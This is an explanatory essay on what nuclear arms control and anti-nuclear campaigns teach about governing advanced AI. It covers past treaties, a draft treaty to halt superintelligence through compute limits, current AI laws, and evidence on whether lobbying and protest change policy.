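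Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, and that success would have taken something like Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength on both sides. Their argument is persuasive, although historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and we can't tell from a single failure which of several causes mattered most.

Zaidi and Dafoe also draw a hopeful lesson for AI, which is that officials will consider ideas that would normally sound naive after a big enough shock. Within a year of using the atomic bomb, and while it was still the only country that had one, the United States adopted a plan to hand the weapon to an international body. But the bombing of Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger, and AI may not give such a clear warning before it is too late. Private companies are developing AI, and other countries find it harder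 to monitor from a distance than nuclear tests. More nuclear weapons also add little to a country's power once it can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe thought that relations between the great powers were at least less hostile than in 1946, but the American chip controls that began the next year have reduced that advantage.

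*The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post written partly to find lessons about AI, suggests that targeted, partial enforcement may be much more feasible than a monopoly over a dangerous technology. Governments took the partial approach after 1946, restricting one kind of test or weapon at a time.

### Agreements that got further

The table compares five arms agreements with the Montreal Protocol, which deals with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

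| Agreement | Substitute | Military value given up | How members check | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Underground tests | Little | Their own instruments | Underground tests that leaked fallout across borders |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | An ally's protection | Potentially great | International inspectors | Secret work in Iraq, Libya and North Korea; safeguards violations by Iran |
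| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Little in American eyes, more in Soviet eyes | No inspections | A large secret Soviet programme |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Safer chemicals | None; the cost was commercial | National reports and air sampling | Illegal production in China after 2012 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Conventional explosives | Little against troops with masks, more against civilians | International inspectors | Syrian attacks; Russian nerve agents |
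| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Ordinary weapons; lasers that dazzle | Little | No inspections | None confirmed |

The test ban shows how governments can avoid the problem of inspection by banning less. After years of public protest about fallout, American, British and Soviet negotiators tried to ban all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on the number of inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered at most three. So they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside, and allowed underground tests. The United States conducted about two-thirds of its nuclear tests after the treaty. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

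The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires much more. It recognises five nuclear powers, and every other member promises never to acquire the bomb and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, members get help with civil nuclear power, and the five promise to negotiate on disarmament. Of the other four states with nuclear weapons, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

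That pattern could mean that the treaty works, or that states join only if they have already decided against the bomb. South Africa dismantled its bombs before it joined in 1991. Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear rivalry and agreed to inspect each other several years before they joined. Sweden had lost interest in a bomb by the time it signed, partly because of the cost. American protection explains other cases. South Korea and Taiwan depended for their defence on the United States, which pressed them in the 1970s to stop their weapons work.

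Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate these explanations in a 2016 statistical study, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*. Even after accounting for the fact that states with little interest in the bomb are more likely to join the treaty, they found that members were less likely to pursue one. The treaty is therefore probably part of the reason there are nine nuclear states and not twenty-five, but nobody can say how large a part. It most plausibly helps in regions where each state would rather do without a bomb as long as its neighbours do too. This is the assurance game, in which verification can be enough to keep states from building one. When a government wants a bomb whatever its neighbours do, inspections mostly make the work slower and harder to hide.

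The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, because his advisers thought germs were slow and unpredictable weapons that poorer countries might copy, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Soviet leaders signed the convention and then expanded their own programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Some scientists in the programme later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have shown them otherwise, although it is doubtful that Soviet leaders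 would have let inspectors in.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 70,000 tonnes. But Syria continued to use chemical weapons against its own people after joining in 2013, even though it gave up most of its stock. Investigators found the Syrian government responsible for several attacks. In 2017 Russia vetoed sanctions in the Security Council and, later that year, an extension of the investigation.

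Syria's case supports Baruch's concern about the veto a little. His critics called the veto irrelevant because, if a country broke an atomic treaty, the others could go to war without asking the Security Council. They were right about a breach serious enough for a war, but when a breach is serious and nobody wants to fight over it, a veto can protect the violator from any penalty short of war.

The Montreal Protocol was easier because companies could see a profit in obeying it. DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), was already working on replacements. Countries also had reasons to join, because members stopped trading CFCs with non-members and rich members paid poorer ones to switch. Production fell by about 99 per cent. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than it should have, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China.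 Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. The scientists could detect the breach without entering Chinese factories, but few weapons can be monitored this way.

### The end of New START

Even an agreement with good verification can end when a new rival appears. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. It allowed 18 inspections a year and required regular data exchanges (Straight Arrow News, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended participation in 2023 but continued to observe the limits (Drozdenko 2026, *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*).

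The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Russia had offered to keep the main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter the offer sounded like a good idea, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, he apparently never replied. On the day the treaty expired, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". His administration says any future agreement must include China.

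On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks, but Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that they set no timetable. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that China, which has more than 600 warheads, wants the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 each, to make deep cuts before it accepts any limits. So in early December 2026, for the first time in decades, no treaty limited the size of the American or Russian arsenal.

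### When does arms control succeed?

After reviewing many past arms control agreements, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that an agreement's success depends on its desirability and feasibility. States find an agreement more desirable when the weapon seems horrible and has little military value. An agreement is more feasible when it is clear what it forbids, states can comply and check that others do, and only a few countries need to take part.

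The ban on blinding lasers mostly fits. Permanently blinding soldiers seems cruel, and an army that wants to disable them has plenty of other weapons. The rule is also fairly clear, because it covers lasers designed to blind but not those that measure distances or guide bombs. The ban appears to have held without inspections.

The 1972 ban on biological weapons would have looked much the same to officials in Washington. The weapons were horrible, the Americans had little use for them, and nobody could inspect for compliance. The Soviet Union went on to commit one of the worst violations in the history of arms control. Scharre and Lamberth's conditions can explain the difference, because Soviet leaders evidently valued the weapons more than the Americans did, but the Americans did not know that when they signed. Whether a ban holds depends on how much the weapon is worth to the government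 that wants it most, and that government has good reason to hide its interest.

The two cases suggest that a ban without inspections is safe only if a single violator could not do much harm. A few illegal blinding lasers wouldn't decide a war, but an escaped smallpox weapon could have killed millions of people.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

A ban on the most advanced AI would have to prevent every violation, if its supporters are right about the danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They want to postpone it, perhaps for decades, until researchers can show that they know how to make it safe.

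The United States and China would lead the agreement and persuade or pressure other countries to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The draft treaty's main limits apply to training runs, whose size developers measure in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run takes. The treaty would forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would forbid training another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

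To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one. But ten thousand hidden chips would pass the upper threshold in less than two and a half days, and by one estimate, smugglers took at least that many into China in 2024. So Scher and colleagues insist on finding the chips that people already own as well as tracking new ones. They would use sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies and informers.

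The treaty would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would need only 10²² a little over four years from now, and anyone could then train it without approval. Advances could also come suddenly. The *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, brought about as much progress as two ordinary years. Governments would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

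Governments would start with measures to build trust and share information, and add restrictions as political support grew. This order also raises the question of who reveals secrets first, which helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. That question may be easier to settle now. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, but the best Chinese AI models are only months behind the American ones, so both countries have secrets to protect and could open their data centres at the same time.

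### Feasibility and surveillance

The proposal is fairly feasible by Scharre and Lamberth's standards, because a limit on FLOP is clear and a few companies in a few countries make nearly all advanced chips. Desirability is the main problem. Governments and companies expect AI to be enormously valuable, and many officials do not believe it could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist, but they think leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

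Technical change is another problem, because developers can now improve a model by letting it do more computation when it answers a question, and limits on training do not cover that. The ban must also come before anyone trains a model that could do much of the work of AI research. After that, governments would have to control how people use their chips as well as what they train. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be enough if governments adopted it soon, but say delay could undermine it. The monitoring would also expose commercial and military secrets, and Soviet leaders had the same difficulty with inspectors.

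Critics may fear the treaty more than the technology, because governments would track computers and researchers for decades, and a dishonest government could use those powers against its opponents. The limit of 16 chips would apply to universities and small companies as well as large laboratories. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is far away or impossible, people would live under surveillance for little benefit.

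Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a less demanding first step. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) They want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and equipment needed to halt AI development, before deciding whether to use it. People who disagree about the danger could still support having that option. But much of the design is missing. The paper lists about 400 open research questions, many of them about how to build or use the switch. Barnett and Scher also compare a halt with three other policies. They rate its risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low, but partly agree with critics by rating its risk of a lasting bad regime as medium.

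Enforcement against a powerful country would be the hardest part. The draft treaty begins with diplomacy and sanctions, but lets members go further to disrupt a project that threatens everyone. This might work against a small state, but attacking a data centre in a state with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent.

### The laws that exist

No country had a law like this in late 2026. The White House accord that six American technology companies signed in September is voluntary, and the new talks between the United States and China have set no limits on AI. Existing AI laws mostly require companies to describe and manage the risks of models they have already decided to build.

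| Law | Which models | Main duties | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, with some exceptions | Assess and reduce serious risks; protect the model from theft; report serious incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
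| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Much the same as California | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |

The extra European duties start at training runs ten times as large as the smallest one MIRI's treaty would forbid, and California's start at a hundred times that size. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union also bans a few uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, but it has postponed its main rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028.

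These laws may still lead to stronger ones. Officials will learn which companies train the largest models and what goes wrong with those models, and an agreement to limit training would need that information. But the European law exempts military uses, which competing governments want most. American states cannot negotiate with China, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

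The European Commission has the strongest power under any of these laws. Since August 2026, it has been able to make a company restrict a dangerous general-purpose model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. A company would have a strong reason to comply in order to keep its European customers, but it could still sell the model everywhere else and train the next one.

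## Do campaigns and private lobbying change policy?

People who fear a technology but hold no office can try to get a government to pass a law or sign a treaty, either by talking privately to leaders or by mobilising the public. Nuclear scientists tried private talks first.

### Insiders who failed

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943 and learned in London how far the Allied bomb project had got. He joined the project but began to worry about what would happen after the war. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it. Otherwise, he thought, Soviet leaders would lose all trust in their allies, and nobody would be able to negotiate controls.

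*Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006) describes how Bohr's friends got him meetings with Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt. He saw Churchill on 16 May 1944. The president of the Royal Society had feared, correctly, that Churchill would not understand Bohr's "inarticulate whisper". Churchill was busy preparing for D-Day, hardly let Bohr explain himself, and spent much of the time talking to his science adviser. Roosevelt was much friendlier on 26 August, when he praised Bohr's ideas and promised to raise them with Churchill.

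Three weeks later the two leaders agreed to do the opposite. They refused to tell the world about the bomb and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians", according to Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*. They distrusted him because a Soviet physicist had invited him to Moscow, and because he had discussed the bomb with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge who wasn't cleared to know about it. Churchill's adviser and Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, both defended Bohr to Roosevelt, but this didn't change the policy (Bush, *Bush's Memo of Conference*).

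In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), seven scientists on the bomb project in Chicago, including Szilárd, advised the government on 11 June not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They argued that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years, and that the United States could not corner the world's uranium. Nor would more and bigger bombs make the country safe, because an enemy who feared being outgunned might strike first. Safety therefore depended, they concluded, on an international agreement, which only a lack of trust could prevent. A surprise attack on a city would destroy that trust, so they proposed showing the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

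Franck and colleagues also argued to readers who thought agreement was impossible that, if an arms race was inevitable, the United States should want it to start as late as possible so that its own lead could grow in the meantime. Other countries would join the race more slowly if they had to guess whether a bomb would work, so even people who expected a race had a reason to keep the bomb hidden rather than use it. The group expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the first Soviet test came four years later.

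On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, had already recommended using it without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), when James Franck took the report to Washington, an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was away. Stimson may never have seen it. The physicist Arthur Compton attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save, and arguing that unless the bomb was used, the world would not have adequate warning of what another war would bring. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, the committee's scientific advisers, then reported that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb.

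In July Szilárd organised a petition to Truman. His first draft opposed any use of the bomb. The final version said only that attacks on Japan could not be justified until the United States had published its surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) counts 69 signatures in Chicago and 67 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the military stopped people from circulating the petition. Edward Teller took it to Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him not to collect signatures there. According to the museum, General Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, then held it until August. By then Stimson was in Europe. His assistant filed the petition as secret, and Truman never saw it.

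### Must one be the decision-maker?

The analysts Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis concluded from these failures that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to leaders are not enough to influence decisions reliably. They argued that anyone who wants that influence has to be the person who makes the decisions.

Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) supports this by comparing Szilárd with Bush. In May 1945 Szilárd met James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, and suggested that scientists advise the cabinet directly. Byrnes wrote that Szilárd's wish to take part in policymaking "made an unfavorable impression on me". Bush had moved to Washington before the war, learned how the government worked, and won over Roosevelt's closest aide. In 1940 he got the president's approval for a new organisation for weapons research in less than ten minutes.

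But Bush got control of research partly by leaving policy to politicians and generals, and policy was what Szilárd cared about. When Bush did try to change nuclear policy, he did no better than Szilárd. In 1952 he urged the State Department to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test, but the government went ahead.

The failures of 1944 and 1945 have other explanations. The scientists couldn't appeal to the public because the bomb was secret. The Franck Report came after the main recommendation, and the petition never reached Truman, so we don't know whether it would have persuaded him. Burja and Lerangis also chose cases in which scientists failed. A better test of their claim would use cases where people without the power to decide seem to have got some of what they wanted.

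### The atomic scientists' campaign of 1945–46

The first such case came in October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, when Truman backed the May–Johnson bill. The bill would have put atomic energy under a commission of soldiers and civilians and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. Bush and Groves testified for it. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence thought it acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, but many less famous scientists did not.

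*December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes how scientists at the four main project sites took turns going to Washington, where they met senators three times a week. They also spoke to the press and the public. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced another that put a civilian agency in charge, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The scientists' new federation had about 3,000 members at its height, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*.

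This is strong evidence against Burja and Lerangis's claim in its strict form. The campaigners made none of the decisions, but they beat the officials who had been running the project and several of their most eminent colleagues. They were better organised than Szilárd had been in July, and they could finally talk about the bomb in public. Their request was also easier to grant, because Congress could create a civilian agency without Stalin's agreement, and many members already disliked the idea of the army running a new industry.

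The scientists won less than they wanted. After news of a spy ring in February 1946, Congress added harsh penalties for revealing nuclear secrets. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the military took custody of nearly every nuclear weapon, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The scientists' larger aim, international control, failed with the Baruch Plan in 1946.

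### Pugwash and Soviet policy

Starting in 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately at the Pugwash conferences. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project, helped run them. Participants attended as individuals, but many knew people in their governments.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case that these meetings changed policy in *Unarmed Forces*. His best example is missile defence. In 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues that missile defences would fail against a determined enemy and make each side build more missiles to overcome them. According to Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics*, two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped persuade their government of this. In 1972 the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

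Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes a 1972 document from the Soviet archives in which Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six treaties, including the ABM Treaty and the test ban. But Millionshchikov had taken part in Pugwash himself and was reporting to the academy that sponsored it. According to notes of a 1994 conversation with Evangelista, he had found less in the archives than one might hope (Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*).

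Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, re-examined the same case and found only weak evidence that the scientists had changed their government's position. Soviet leaders may well have wanted to limit defences anyway, because defences were expensive and the two sides now had roughly equal forces. Rani still guesses that Pugwash contributed a good deal, since it gave leaders a reason to favour limits that already suited them.

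Evangelista argues that scientists had more influence in the Soviet Union partly because its leaders respected them and gave some of them privileged access, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups. Evgeny Velikhov, who led a committee of Soviet scientists against the nuclear threat, was a friend of Mikhail Gorbachev, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). In 1986 Velikhov's academy and an American environmental group agreed to put American earthquake detectors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. This gave a private group something close to the inspections on Soviet soil that governments had failed to agree on in 1963.

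Andrei Sakharov's influence is harder to judge. After he returned from exile in December 1986, he argued publicly that Gorbachev should stop making arms cuts conditional on limits to Reagan's planned missile defence, "Star Wars", because the system would never work well enough to matter. Soviet leaders adopted this view two weeks later, according to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*. But Jeremy Stone, who ran the Federation of American Scientists, had argued in Moscow in April 1985 that arms cuts would remove American support for Star Wars. Sakharov may have strengthened a case that Gorbachev was already close to accepting.

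### Fallout and the test ban

Mass protest against nuclear weapons grew after the Bravo test of March 1954. Its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died. People who had seen nuclear war as a future danger learned that the tests themselves could harm them. The explosions produced strontium-90, which behaves like calcium, so it passed into milk and then into children's bones. Scientists measured the strontium in baby teeth that volunteers collected in St Louis, and found that it rose as testing went on.

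In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling started a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear weapons tests. He gave it to the United Nations in January 1958 with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries. That year the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain all stopped testing while they negotiated.

The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *The Struggle Against the Bomb* (1993–2003) that governments restrained themselves mainly because the public made them. His best evidence is what leaders said in private. When Edward Teller objected to a halt in nuclear testing in 1958, Eisenhower replied that world opinion was even more powerful than thermonuclear weapons. Eisenhower had little reason to say this to a weapons designer unless he believed it.

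However, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, ending the halt. Soviet citizens could not hold protests like those in the West, and Western opinion did not stop Khrushchev. The test ban treaty came in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Khrushchev and Kennedy. Kennedy also hoped a ban would slow China's bomb programme.

Campaigners also took part in the diplomacy. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found the main American anti-testing group, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Kennedy then asked him to help organise public support for the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

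Protest probably explains the 1958 testing halt better than the treaty's timing, for which the missile crisis seems more important. Protest also helps explain which tests the treaty banned. Most protesters feared fallout, so a ban that left out underground tests satisfied many of them, and the movement then shrank.

### The Nuclear Freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to check on the other. The idea was easy to explain, and it didn't require Americans to trust the Soviet Union or disarm first.

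On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people marched in New York, in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. That November, voters approved a nuclear weapons freeze in every state that held a referendum on it except Arizona, eight of nine in all. The House of Representatives defeated a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982, but passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983.

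The House resolution was not binding, so members could please voters who wanted a freeze without giving up any weapons. Three weeks after passing it, the House released money for the MX, a new missile that could carry ten warheads. The Senate rejected a freeze that autumn. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

Yet Reagan's policy did change. He took office criticising arms control and planning a large nuclear build-up. In April 1982 he said that nobody could win a nuclear war, and he told people protesting against such a war, "I'm with you." Talks on long-range weapons opened that June. In 1985 he and Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won, and in December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles.

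Wittner credits the movement for much of this. He quotes Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, who said that the White House took the freeze seriously as a threat to its weapons programme in Congress. Gorbachev acknowledged that his "new thinking" drew on the ideas of scientists, doctors and peace groups. A review in Physics Today of Evangelista's book accepts that such groups were partly responsible for Gorbachev's 1985 halt to Soviet testing.

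Others give the credit to Reagan, who had long hated nuclear weapons, and to the military pressure he put on the Soviet Union. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer emphasised a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack. She argued that such scares led Reagan to adopt a softer policy by January 1984. Gorbachev took power 14 months later, so his leadership can't explain Reagan's shift, though it can explain why the talks succeeded after earlier Soviet leaders had walked out of them in 1983.

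The dates suggest that the Freeze affected what Reagan said and how soon he began to negotiate. He made his conciliatory remarks and opened talks in the spring and summer of 1982, when the movement was growing fastest and before the war scare. There is much less evidence that the Freeze stopped any weapon. In Western Europe even larger protests failed to keep out new American missiles, which began to arrive in late 1983 and were removed only under the treaty with Gorbachev.

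### A ban without the nuclear powers

The most recent large anti-nuclear campaign started with countries without nuclear weapons. In 2017 the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a coalition of activist groups, helped persuade 122 states to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The coalition won that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

The physicist Mian (2019) regards the treaty as historic because states without nuclear weapons wrote it despite opposition from states that had them. It forbids members even to threaten to use nuclear weapons, so it directly challenges nuclear deterrence. But no nuclear-armed state has signed it. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, explains in Hear This Idea's *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War* that the treaty's supporters hope to stigmatise the weapons over time.

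So far, the campaign to stigmatize nuclear weapons has changed the law only for countries that already had none. It has had less effect on arsenals than the Freeze, whose supporters could at least vote against members of Congress. Stigma has worked slowly against other weapons, so it is too early to call the campaign a failure.

### What makes protest effective

Historical cases are hard to interpret because many things happened at once. Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, tells donors that nobody really knows which efforts, including grassroots campaigns, reduce nuclear danger. Social scientists have tried to isolate the effect of protest in other fields.

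Weather affects how many people attend a protest but has little other connection with their politics, so researchers can use it to estimate the effect of turnout. Andreas Madestam and colleagues did so in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), a study of the conservative Tea Party rallies held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Places without rain had larger rallies, and later had stronger local movements, more Republican votes in 2010 and representatives who voted more conservatively. Each additional protester brought the Republicans well over one additional vote. This is some of the best evidence that turnout itself matters, but the rallies supported one side of an existing party conflict, and protests about a technology may not.

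Violence can reverse a protest's effect on voters. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near non-violent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in presidential elections. Using rainfall to isolate the effect of violent protests in 1968, he estimated that they moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 per cent, probably enough to decide the election.

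Campaigners also disagree about whether radical groups help moderate ones by making them look reasonable or harm them by discrediting the whole cause. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate animal rights or climate group, which was always described the same way, and a second group in the same movement, which was sometimes radical. They supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property, but not when only its goals were radical.

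A real protest produced a similar but small result. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a busy motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to show larger increases. The study had no comparison group that had missed the news, so something else that week could have contributed to the rise.

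These findings don't mean that extreme tactics help a cause overall. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments in which people supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or used other tactics that seemed harmful or disruptive. A radical group may therefore lose support while increasing support for moderate groups in the same cause. Whether the cause gains depends on having a well-known moderate group for people to support and on protesters avoiding violence that frightens voters.

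### Do frightening messages work?

Campaigners against dangerous technologies also have to decide how much to frighten people. Psychologists have mostly studied this with health warnings. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples containing more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations compared with milder messages or none. This means the average person who saw a frightening message scored higher on these measures than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

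Frightening messages had about twice as large an effect when they also told people that they could do something about the danger (0.43, compared with 0.21). Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign that fear made people less likely to act, even when the message offered no remedy.

*Threatening Communication* (2013), by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok, had reached a less encouraging conclusion. It covered only the few experiments that varied both the threat and people's confidence in the remedy and then measured behaviour. In those experiments, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to carry out the remedy. The result is less certain because there were so few experiments, but it is more relevant to campaigners, who want people to act and not only to feel concerned.

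A study of climate messages is more relevant here than one about vaccines, because people can get vaccinated on their own but cannot stop a technology alone. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy information about climate change increased sharing of a post about it the most, by 12 per cent. But none of the 11 got people to do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting.

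Fear seems to spread a message more easily than it gets people to do hard work. If so, campaigners who call a technology both deadly and unstoppable give up the most useful part of their message. The Freeze campaigners frightened people with descriptions of nuclear war, but they also asked for something simple, a vote for the freeze.

### Campaigns against advanced AI

PauseAI, founded in 2023 by the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, takes a similar approach. It wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. Its members write to politicians and hold small, legal demonstrations. In June 2025, about 60 of them staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of releasing a model before publishing the safety information it had promised. Two months later,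 60 British parliamentarians signed a PauseAI letter making the same complaint.

StopAI, a group based in the San Francisco area, uses civil disobedience to campaign for a permanent ban on AGI. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. In September 2025 an activist from the group began a hunger strike outside Anthropic. Another man fasted outside DeepMind with the modest request that its chief executive say he would stop building frontier models if every other major company did.

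In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after hearing that a man formerly associated with StopAI might want to hurt employees. StopAI said it had cut ties with him and remained non-violent. In the studies above, moderates gained from a radical group's disruptive tactics, but violence in 1968 lost votes for its cause. An attack on AI researchers could do PauseAI far more harm than StopAI's blockades.

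Other campaigners have sought support from well-known people. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published at the same time, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it.

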